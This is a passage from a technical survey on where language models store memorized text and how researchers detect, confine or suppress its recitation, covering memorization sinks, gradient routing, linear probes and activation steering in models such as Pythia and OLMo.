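A small edit can stop a model from reciting text that is stored in many places. In the earlier toy network, neurons A and B back each other up, so silencing A alone doesn't stop the recitation. But if OVE changes A's contribution from 1 to −3.2, the correct token's score falls from 2 to −2.2, below the runner-up's 0.6, and the recitation stops even though B still holds a complete copy.

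OVE's results in OLMo-7B fit this explanation. When Hakimi and colleagues silenced OVE's selected neurons instead of editing them, 71.9% of the passages were recoverable, compared with 24.45% after the edit. The choice of neurons matters, because the same kind of edit to random neurons left every passage recoverable. But most of OVE's success comes from making neurons suppress the memorized tokens, which is possible wherever the text is stored. The researchers also subtracted a fixed vector from the activations during generation, which changed no weights and left 28.4% of the passages recoverable.

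A failed edit is also ambiguous. If text survives after an experimenter silences five neurons, the rest of the network can produce it, but the search may have missed the few neurons that mattered most. Evidence for distributed storage is stronger when the text keeps returning after repeated, wider searches, as memorized pictures did after pruning in image generators. Evidence for compact storage would require silencing a few components without reversing their effects. The text would then have to disappear under every prompt and decoding method while similar memorized texts survived, and none of these edits has met that standard.

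The number of weights an edit deletes doesn't settle the question either. BalancedSubnet deleted roughly 2% to 10% of Pythia's weights, which is at least 138 million in the 6.9-billion-weight model. It targeted 505 suffixes of 40 tokens each, which contain at most about 315,000 bits of information, so it deleted more than 400 weights per bit. The memories may be spread very thinly across the weights, or BalancedSubnet may have deleted many weights that contributed little to them. In the smaller Pythia-1B, Eichin and colleagues interrupted recitation with far fewer deletions.

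## Can training confine memorization to chosen neurons?

To remove a memorized text from a trained model, researchers must first find where it is stored, and the methods for finding it are imprecise. Some researchers therefore choose which neurons will hold memorized content before training starts, then delete those neurons afterward. The question is then whether training can confine memorized content to those neurons without making the network worse at everything else.

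### Example-tied dropout

Ordinary dropout disables neurons at random. In example-tied dropout, which Maini and colleagues designed after their neuron search, the choice depends on the training example. A fixed share of the neurons in each layer stay on throughout training. The rest are memorization neurons, and each training image is assigned a small set of them. When the network trains on an image, only that image's set is switched on, alongside the shared neurons. The sets overlap because there are far more images than neurons. After training, the researchers switch off the memorization neurons and keep only the shared ones.

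They trained ResNet-9 this way on three datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. In each dataset, 10% of the labels were wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after they switched off the memorization neurons.

| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced | Correctly labeled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
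| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

Even a network trained without the wrong labels would match a few of them by chance. After the removal, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 17.3% of new images. If its mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, it should give about 1.9% of the mislabeled images the same wrong label they were assigned. The same calculation gives 1.2% for SVHN and 0.1% for MNIST. The shared neurons therefore stored almost none of the wrong labels.

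They probably did hold details of some correctly labeled images, because on CIFAR-10 they were still about 8 percentage points more accurate on those than on new images. Most of the correctly labeled images the network forgot were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabeled in the original dataset, and a network is most likely to have memorized images like these. Accuracy on new images still rose, but forgetting the wrong labels contributed to that, so the rise doesn't show whether forgetting unusual images reduces accuracy.

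A shortage of neurons doesn't explain the result, because ResNet-9 still reproduced at least 99.5% of the wrong labels with ordinary dropout, or in a sparse network with a similar share of its weights. The share of neurons that stay on does affect the result. As Maini and colleagues raised it from 10% to 60%, with a fifth of the neurons assigned to each image, the share of wrong labels the network still reproduced after the removal rose from 2.8% to 6.9%. Accuracy on correctly labeled training images rose from 86.9% to 95.0%.

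### Gradient routing

Example-tied dropout controls which neurons are active. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave every neuron active and control which ones learn from each example. Training computes gradients backward through the network, from the loss to each unit. Gradient routing multiplies each step of that calculation by a number α, which the experimenter sets for each training example:

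routed gradient at v = Σ α(v,u) × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

The sum covers every unit u that receives v's output. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 on one connection blocks learning along that connection.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16. A separate decoder that received only the second 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4.

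Their experiments with language models concerned topics, not memorized passages. One showed that deleting the chosen neurons can also harm performance on ordinary text, a problem that affects memorization too. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. The researchers had to train the model further on ordinary text to repair the damage. After that repair and a brief attempt to reteach virology, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above on ordinary text.

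### Why blocking gradients is not enough

Ghosal and colleagues tried a similar method on memorized text, using the TinyStories data described earlier, in which a few stories repeat many times and the rest appear once. In every MLP layer, the repeated stories could change only the memorization neurons, and the other stories could change only the remaining neurons.

This method, called gradient masking, failed in two ways. The model learned more slowly and predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did, even with all its neurons in place. Most of its neurons never learned from the repeated stories, which also contain useful English. Removing the memorization neurons made these predictions even worse, and the damage from removal grew as training went on.

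Ghosal and colleagues attribute that damage to co-adaptation. Gradient masking stops a memorization neuron from learning from ordinary text, but the neuron still affects the output on that text. Suppose the correct next token in an ordinary story should get a score of 3, and a memorization neuron contributes 1. The other neurons learn to supply only 2. Deleting the memorization neuron then lowers the score to 2, although a model trained without that neuron would have learned to give 3.

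They proved a version of this for a two-layer linear network in which only the second layer learns. The network sees the memorized example once, then takes N more training steps on other examples. After the memorization neuron is gone, the network's output for an input x differs from that of a network that never saw the example by at least

N × γ × (1 − γ)^N × c² × (length of x)

where γ is the learning rate and c is a positive lower limit on how much any two training inputs overlap. The overlap matters because a neuron that stayed at zero on all other inputs would give the rest of the network nothing to compensate for.

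The bound grows only at first, although Ghosal and colleagues say this analysis predicts that co-adaptation grows with training. With a learning rate of 0.01, the part of the bound that depends on N and γ reaches about 0.37 after 100 steps and falls to 0.0004 after 1,000. The real difference could stay large, since the bound is only a minimum. The growing damage in the TinyStories model supports their claim better than the theorem does.

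Co-adaptation may be avoidable if the rest of the network is regularly trained without the neurons that will later be removed. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set the removable weights to zero while training on a tenth of the ordinary text. When they later deleted those weights to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model predicted text on other topics about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation. They measured knowledge of a whole topic but didn't test whether the model could recite particular texts.

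### Memorization sinks

To avoid both failures, Ghosal and colleagues let some neurons learn from all the text and make the others switch on and off with the text. They call the second group memorization sinks. The method works as follows:

1. Give every training sequence an identifier. In the small experiments this is its number in the dataset. In the larger ones it is a hash, a number computed from the document's tokens.
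2. Divide the neurons in each MLP layer into shared neurons (70% in the main small experiment) and a pool of sinks (30%).
3. Use the identifier to choose which 30% of the sinks to switch on. The choice looks random, but the same sequence gets the same sinks every time it appears.
4. Train the shared neurons and the active sinks together in the usual way, without blocking any gradients.
5. After training, switch off all the sinks.

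Ghosal and colleagues rely on interference during training to separate memorized content from the rest of what the model learns, without specifying which content is memorized. Many texts share the same grammar, so training on one reinforces what the model learned from the others. The exact wording of a single story isn't reinforced this way, and training on other text gradually erases it.

Suppose the model sees a story once after every 100 other texts. Each time, the score of the story's next token rises by 1 through the shared neurons and by 1 through the story's sinks. Each other text then removes 1% of that gain from every neuron it activates. All 100 texts activate the shared neurons, so those neurons lose the whole gain before the story returns. About 30 of the texts activate any given sink, so the sinks keep about 0.7. After ten rounds, the sinks add about 7 to the score and the shared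 neurons add nothing.

A second effect strengthens the separation. Once the sinks predict the story well, little error is left for the shared neurons to correct, so training pushes them less to memorize it. The shared neurons in the TinyStories model seemed to memorize some of the repeated text early on and lose it later. When the researchers tested the model without its sinks, its loss on the repeated stories began to rise later in training.

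They also followed a single story that appeared once every 40 training steps. In an ordinary model, the loss on that story fell when it appeared and rose again in between. These swings were smaller in a model with sinks, as the interference account predicts.

The mathematical support is weaker. Ghosal and colleagues derive a limit on how often a sink can be active and still retain more of a memory than the shared neurons do. For a sink that is active on 30% of other text, their condition holds only if every token's score is within about 0.3 of zero. The most likely token would then be less than twice as likely as the least likely one, but in a trained language model the ratio is far larger.

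### How much memorized text the sinks collect

In the TinyStories experiment, the model with its sinks turned off predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. It also did better than a model trained without the repeated stories, so the shared neurons had learned something general from those stories. This is a clear improvement over gradient masking, even though the model had never been trained with all of its sinks off.

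An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. Without its sinks, the sink model's loss on them rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them. For example, if the model that hadn't memorized the stories had a loss of 1.5, the sink model would have a loss of about 1.0. It would typically give each correct token a probability of about 0.37, compared with 0.22 for the other model. The shared neurons therefore still held part of the memorized text.

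Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a general collection of language-model training text, and the repeated text was 5,000 stories from TinyStories. Under ordinary training, the loss on repeated stories fell to about 1/200 of the loss on new ones. Training with sinks and then switching them off for testing closed at least half of that gap. Both models predicted new stories about as well as, or better than, models that saw each of the 5,000 stories only once.

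Up to half of the gap remained, so the paper's word "isolating" is a little strong for what happened to memorization. The researchers also measured loss rather than recitation, and a model with a higher loss may still recite a passage. They didn't test the models against extraction attacks and list this as future work.

The method worked best when each sequence activated about 30% of the sinks and failed at 70%, when the sinks had little protection from other text. It also worsened predictions on new stories more in small models than in large ones.

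### Recognizing repeated text

Sinks can protect a memory only if the text activates the same sinks each time it appears. To test this, Ghosal and colleagues sometimes gave repeated stories the wrong identifier. The method tolerated errors in up to 10% of cases, but at 50% it isolated the memorized text less well.

Relying on a hash could be a serious limitation for text from the web, because a hash identifies only exact copies. A document with one changed word will normally get a different identifier and different sinks. The two versions are still almost the same text, so they would reinforce each other in the shared neurons, just as grammar does. Near copies matter for memorization because many sequences that Pythia seems to memorize from few appearances are variants of more common texts, as Huang and colleagues found.

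### Separate sinks for each source

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, gave each source, either one article or a group of related documents, its own selection of sinks. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article switched on 100 of the sinks. To remove an article, they switched on the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own.

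The researchers compared switching sinks with retraining a model without the article. They called a fact unique if it appeared in only one article and the retrained model couldn't predict it, which is close to Feldman's definition of memorization. Switching sinks sharply reduced recall of unique facts but hardly changed recall of facts that also appeared elsewhere or that the retrained model could infer. Two methods that train a finished model to forget an article reduced recall of shared facts about as quickly as recall of unique ones.

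A second experiment included the kind of attack that the earlier paper lacked. The researchers trained a model on web text and the seven *Harry Potter* books, with the books as a single source. They then used an automated search to find short prompts that would make the model produce passages from the books, and scored the results by

compression ratio = (length of the passage) / (length of the shortest prompt found that produces it)

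A high ratio suggests the words came from the model rather than the prompt. With the books' sinks off, the ratios were comparable to those of a model trained without the books. Further training on part of the books also didn't bring back the rest any faster than that model learned it. In an ordinary model that had unlearned the books after training, ten steps of further training undid the unlearning.

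These are the best results so far for confining memorized content, but the model may have had little verbatim text to remove. Even with the books' sinks on, it didn't finish the first book's opening sentence when given the start, and wrote about "members of Hogwarts" instead. The same test would be more convincing on a model that could recite whole pages.

Switching sinks off also leaves the books in the weights, and anyone with access to the model could switch the sinks back on. The researchers suggest permanently deleting a source's sinks, but they didn't report testing this. In the Wikipedia model, two articles share an average of 1.25 of their 100 sinks, so deleting one article should do little harm to another. But if the publisher deleted 100 articles, the remaining articles would lose about 72% of their sinks on average.

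The method may also fail to confine text that appears in many sources. The shared neurons are supposed to keep whatever several sources have in common, which would include a passage they all quote word for word. The newsletter sign-up form that GPT-Neo reproduces could therefore end up in those neurons if many sites had copied it. Since language models mostly reproduce text that was repeated many times in their training data, some of the most easily extracted passages might be the hardest to confine.

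In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) used a related design to improve recall instead of removing it. They attached a large bank of extra weights to small language models and loaded only the part that matched a document's topic. Their largest model's accuracy on the atomic numbers of the rarest elements rose from 17% to 83%. In a smaller model, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. These tests measured recall of facts, not of memorized passages, but the gains were largest for rare elements, as one would expect if separate weights protect rarely seen information from interference.

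### What engineered memories reveal about ordinary ones

Sinks show that a language model can keep much of its memorized text in separate neurons and still write as well as an ordinary model. Memorized text therefore doesn't have to be fully entangled with general language ability. This is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' theorem that training can favor entangled memories, because sinks change how training works. The text that stayed in the shared neurons might be entangled with general ability, or the shared neurons might have learned it before the sinks did.

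The success of sinks doesn't show that ordinary networks use anything like them. An ordinary model receives no identifier, so it would first have to learn to recognize a passage from its words. It could in principle form neurons that become active only on that passage, and interference would then favor storing the passage there.

The Pythia results of Eichin and colleagues suggest that interference also shapes memories in ordinary models. Training on other data eroded the memory of often-repeated sequences but mostly spared rarer ones, and weight decay had a similar effect. The rarer sequences seem to be naturally protected, but the protection lies in weight directions, which may involve many neurons that also have other functions.

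Eichin and colleagues found that this erosion weakened as models grew. In the largest models they studied, weight decay slightly favored the memorized text on average. Even without sinks, larger models may therefore preserve memorized text better, which would help explain why they memorize more. That text would have no known location, so nobody could switch it off as they could with text stored in engineered sinks.

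## Can a model's internal states show that it is reciting?

Ordinary models have no engineered sinks to switch off, but we might still be able to tell from their activations when they are reciting. If a separate mechanism handles recitation, some activations should differ when it is active.

Detecting recitation from a component's activations doesn't show that the component stores the text. Suppose the relay in the earlier toy network sends 1, 2 or 3 for a memorized prefix and 0 for all other text. A detector that reads the relay would catch every recitation, although the relay holds no text. Activations could also differ between memorized and other text for reasons unrelated to memory. The model may be unusually confident, or the memorized texts may mostly be licenses and prayers.

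### How a probe works

The usual detector is a linear probe, which computes

P(memorized) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector of activations at one token and layer, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The experimenter labels some texts as memorized and others as not, then trains w and b to match the labels while leaving the model unchanged. High accuracy on new texts means some weighted sum of the activations separates the two groups. It doesn't show which property separates them, and the model may not use that property.

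A probe can separate almost any two groups of texts when there are few texts and each activation vector contains thousands of numbers. When Rupa and Andy trained one on a single memorized text and a single control, it was perfectly accurate in every model because it had learned the tokens. Testing on new texts rules out this shortcut, but others remain. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that the sequences Pythia-1.4B had memorized were, on average, easier to compress and less surprising to the model than other sequences. A probe that appears to detect memorization could therefore be detecting repetitive or predictable text instead.

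A probe can also compute an answer that the model hasn't reached. Du and colleagues therefore checked their addition model with the logit lens as well as with probes. The logit lens requires no training, so it can only detect information that is already in the model's internal states.

### Near-perfect detection in Pythia-1B

Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, collected 100 texts that Pythia-1B had memorized, including speeches, Bible passages and licenses. Slonski paired each with a similar text that the model had not memorized, such as another speech, and labeled 10,000 tokens, half memorized and half not. A single MLP neuron in layer 10 distinguished memorized tokens from the others with 99% accuracy.

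Slonski used another neuron from that layer to label two million tokens of general text, then trained probes on those labels. The probes were 99.9% accurate on tokens held back from training, but this mostly shows that a probe can reproduce the output of a neuron in the same model. Accuracy was also near 100% on a smaller set of matched texts, which is better evidence, although Slonski doesn't say whether any of them were also used to choose the neuron.

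Confidence is a confound because Slonski kept only texts that the model predicted very confidently. One activation in the residual stream tracked certainty in general, correlating at about −0.7 with the probability of the top prediction. To avoid choosing a neuron that tracked only certainty, Slonski added examples of repetition, factual recall and simple patterns, all labeled "not memorized".

Slonski's probe distinguished memory from copying. A model can reproduce a text just because the text is in its prompt. For example, when Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat Wikipedia passages, it behaved the same on passages from its training data as on later ones. Slonski put five exact copies of a memorized speech before the speech itself, and the probe's memorization score at layer 9 fell from 99.8 to 37.6 out of 100, while the score from a similar probe for repetition rose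 to 100.

Other tests suggest that the probe detects familiarity more than recall:

- Five memorized speeches placed before an unmemorized one raised its score at layer 9 from 0.2 to 52 over the first 20 or so tokens, although the model's predictions hardly changed.
- A period between every two words made memorized text much harder for the model to predict, but the probe still mostly recognized it.
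- The probe flagged phrases such as "Click here to" and standard disclaimers that the model had not memorized. These made up 18% of 1,000 flagged sequences that the model predicted poorly. Most of the others were memorized templates with a few changed details.

### Stricter controls

Rupa and Andy also tested Pythia-70M on 30 memorized sequences from its training data, with controls from the same kinds of source. At the best layer, their probe was 96.5% accurate on sequences it had not been trained on. But the model correctly predicted 98% of the tokens in the memorized group and only 35% in the control group, so the probe may have been detecting predictability rather than memorization. In another test, the memorized and control texts shared a prefix and had a similar mix of tokens. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

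Detecting whether a text was in the training data is harder still. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared probes with a classifier that saw only the text. On Wikipedia passages from before and after Qwen2-7B's training, the best probe had an AUC of 0.78, well above the text-only classifier's. The difference in dates may have helped the probe, because newer passages describe newer events. On two collections used in the later training of another model, Tulu 3, where the groups were not split by date, the best AUCs were about 0.55 and 0.61.

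Dai and colleagues also compared what a probe and the model's own output matrix can decode from the model's activations. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen outputs, to train a model to reconstruct its training problems. The correct next token became easier to decode with the output matrix on these problems, relative to problems the model had not seen, but not with a probe. A model can therefore become more likely to reveal training text without any clear change in what its activations contain.

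*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares a model's activations with and without a retrieved document to detect whether the document was in the training data. The paper calls the result a diagnostic signal and not a way to verify the source of a particular answer.

Activations in image generators may also reveal memorization. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that memorized pictures produce "spiky" activations, which vary greatly in size from unit to unit, while other pictures produce more even ones. The spiky activations could come from a few units that store the memorized picture, but they could equally come from a few units that trigger the copying.

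### Guessed and recalled text

Most of these detectors treat memorized text as a single category. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier tested whether different kinds of memorized text involve different attention patterns. They began with a 2024 taxonomy by Prashanth and colleagues, which covers passages where Pythia, given the first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. The taxonomy includes the recited text and the rarer recollected text that Eichin and colleagues studied. It also includes reconstructed text, which appears five times or fewer in the training data, like recollected text, but follows a repeating or counting pattern.

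For a 64-token passage, each attention head produces a 64 × 64 grid of weights, one for every pair of tokens. Dentan and colleagues combined the grids from all the heads in each layer and trained small convolutional networks on the results, treating each passage as an image with one channel per layer. If the taxonomy reflects different attention mechanisms, these networks should be able to sort passages into its categories.

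They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most members of a category and includes few non-members. They scored each taxonomy by its worst category, averaged over three sizes of Pythia. The older taxonomy scored 64.7%. The classifiers did worst on recollected text, putting a third of it in other categories.

Of the 54 taxonomies the researchers tried, the best scored 89.0% and had three categories: not memorized, guessed and recalled. Guessed text follows a template or overlaps heavily with its own prefix. One example is a list of drawing commands that connect R23 to Y3, R24 to Y4 and then R25 to Y5. Recalled text is everything else the model can reproduce, such as a passage of news commentary that appears 783 times in the training data. Three categories make the task easier than four, but the new taxonomy still did better after an adjustment for chance,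 scoring 83.6% compared with 63.7% for the best four-category version.

Dentan and colleagues conclude that models guess a significant share of extractable passages, and that memorization after only a few appearances in the training data may be an illusion. The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. Eichin and colleagues found that rarely repeated sequences behave differently from often-repeated ones during training, and this difference might not appear in attention when the model later produces the text.

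Passages are also labeled "guessed" based on their wording, not on whether a model could produce them without having seen them. A passage may repeat half of its prefix and still contain details that the model has to remember. The definition may explain part of the high score, because heads that link repeated tokens produce visible diagonal lines in the grids. The new overlap rule added little, since merging recited and recollected text while keeping the old definition of reconstructed text already scored 87.7%.

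### Mixed samples in localization studies

Studies that treat all extractable text alike can draw wrong conclusions about memorization. Suppose a model guesses 60 of 100 extractable passages from patterns in the prefix and recalls the other 40. Ablating an attention head that links repeated tokens might stop all 60 guesses without preventing any recall. The experimenter would report that this head accounts for most recitation, although it plays no part in recall. The ablation would also harm the model's handling of lists and code, so memorization would look more entangled with general ability than it is.

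Dentan and colleagues used their classifiers' gradients to see which layers distinguished each category in Pythia-12B. The lower layers mattered most for guessed text, while the last few mattered most for recalled text. The peak for guessed text was at layer 6 of 36, where attention linked repeated parts of the passage. In the last few layers, attention for recalled text went mainly to the few preceding tokens.

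Dentan and colleagues think this explains why Stoehr and colleagues found an important head in a low layer, while Menta and colleagues could suppress recitation in the upper layers. They report that 54% of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset are code, which often follows patterns. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive passages and still found that recitation depended heavily on the early layers. The classifiers also show only where attention patterns differ between categories. Dentan and colleagues didn't ablate those layers to test whether Pythia's recitation depends on them more for one kind of text than for the other.

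### Early answers to familiar problems

Memory can also affect how quickly an answer forms inside a model. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, looked for signs that a model had already seen the problems in a mathematics benchmark, which is known as contamination. They applied the logit lens after each layer, at the point where the model was about to write its answer, and kept only the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9. They then calculated the entropy

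H = −Σ p(d) log p(d)

which is 2.3 when all ten digits are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain of one. A small convolutional network received the digit probabilities, the entropy, the highest probability and the change in each from one layer to the next.

He and colleagues counted a problem as contaminated if the model could complete its text exactly when given part of it. Their clean problems came from benchmarks released after the models. The models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers on contaminated problems than on clean ones. Across four models, the detector flagged 88% to 96% of contaminated problems and 6% to 15% of clean ones. It flagged 56% to 93% of contaminated problems when they were reworded, but only 20% to 78% when they were translated into French.

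Since the two groups came mostly from different benchmarks, the detector may have picked up differences in difficulty or in the form of the answers. A model could also settle early on an easy answer it had never seen. When He and colleagues applied the detector to mathematics questions from MMLU, it flagged 94.9% of them, and the model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on those than on the rest. Either previous exposure or easier questions would explain that gap.

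A controlled injection avoids this issue by testing the same problems before and after exposure. He et al. trained a model on the target problems using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Matrices of higher rank have more trainable weights. They used the same detector throughout.

| LoRA rank | Problem texts completed exactly | Problems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 17.8% | 2.2% |
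| 8 | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 58.9% | 38.0% |
| 512 | 78.5% | 45.1% |

Difficulty can't explain this rise. But the added training may have made the model more decisive on all mathematics problems. A comparison with problems left out of the training could show whether it did. The detector also missed many problems that the model could complete word for word, so a model can recite without committing early.

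### Steering against recitation

Researchers can test whether a signal affects recitation by changing it while the model runs. Activation steering does this by adding a vector to the activations at a chosen layer, without changing the weights. If a detected direction causes recitation, steering against it should stop recitation with less harm to the model's performance than steering equally strongly in some other direction.

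Slonski subtracted activity along the probe's directions, using a search algorithm to choose the strengths. The loss on memorized texts rose to the level of unmemorized ones, whose loss hardly changed. In "I have a dream", the model's top prediction after "one day live in a" changed from "nation" to "house". But Slonski designed the search to produce this pattern of losses and didn't run it with random directions for comparison. Wang and Veitch's results with random attention heads show why that comparison matters.

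Steering a model's activations in random directions can also suppress recitation. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B for the opening lines of 40 famous novels. They steered with randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many simpler features. Strong steering reduced the overlap between the model's output and the real opening lines in all three layers they tested, whether they pushed along a feature or against it, and no particular feature stood out.

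Part of this drop occurred because the model did not answer the question. When steered with a feature for positive sentiment, for example, it began its reply with "This is brilliant! I love it!" The table shows how steering affected paraphrases of ordinary sentences, averaged over steering strengths. BERTScore measures how similar a paraphrase is in meaning to a reference sentence.

| Layer steered | BERTScore | Perplexity relative to the unsteered model |
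|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| 31 | 50.3 | 1.8 |

Steering the latest layer did the least harm, as in Menta and colleagues' experiments on attention. But if almost any strong steering disrupts recitation, then disrupting it by steering along a detected direction is weak evidence that the direction has a special role in recitation.

### Steering only some tokens

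Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, tried to limit the damage by steering only at some tokens. To find those tokens, they compared the model with a reference model that had seen less of the text:

ω = log P(token in the model) − log P(token in the reference model)

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give "is" a high probability, so its ω is near zero. Only the model that has learned the number gives the digits a high probability, so their ω is high. In a test with Pythia, ω identified the tokens that gained most from training on a text, with an AUC of 0.95. The model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.48, no better than chance.

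The reference model is needed only during preparation. At each token the method changes the activations h to

h − β(u · h)v, if |u · h| is above a threshold

and otherwise leaves them alone. The probe direction u decides where to intervene, the steering direction v sets the correction, and β sets its strength. Zhang and colleagues chose u and v to lower the model's probabilities as much as possible at high-ω tokens, while limiting the average size of u · h at the others. The two directions can differ, since the activity that best signals a memorized token may not be what produces it.

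They steered layer 18 in two Pythia models. In Pythia-6.9B, the share of memorized texts the model recited fell from 89.3% to 7.0%. But perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2, meaning the typical probability the model gave the correct token fell by a third. In Pythia-2.8B, recitation fell from 52.9% to 6.9% and perplexity rose from 21.8 to 28.3.

In their comparison, BalancedSubnet left 86.7% of the texts intact in Pythia-6.9B, but Sakarvadia and colleagues had reported only 6.5% for the same model. The comparison may therefore understate what other methods can do.

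Results varied even more in Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers had trained further on texts to memorize. For healthcare texts, steering lowered the reproduction rate from 91% to 3%, but perplexity rose from 1.1 to 20.9. A gentler version, which waited until the probe had crossed its threshold at two tokens in a row, kept perplexity at 1.8, but the reproduction rate was still 60%. When personal details had appeared eight times in training, the model reproduced 84% of them under the stronger version and all of them under the gentler one.

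### Recognition and retrieval

Recitation can leave a detectable signature without having a separate mechanism. A model could recognize a familiar passage in one part of the network and produce its words with the same components it uses for other text. Slonski's period test fits this account, because recognition mostly persisted when prediction failed.

Pythia-70M kept reciting after Rupa and Andy removed their probe's direction from one layer. The probability of a typical memorized token fell by at most 11%. This suggests that the model can recite without the signal, but the evidence is not conclusive because later layers partly rebuilt the signal.

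A better test would give the same passages to two models that differ only in whether they trained on them, so that differences in topic and wording couldn't affect the probe. It would also include passages that both models predict confidently, to check that the probe isn't just detecting confidence. If steering along the resulting direction stopped recitation with less harm than equally well-tuned random directions, the signature would probably be part of how the model recites. Zhang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for ω, which they calculate from the models' outputs. The comparison showed that ω changes with training on a text, but it didn't test whether their activation probe detects the same thing.
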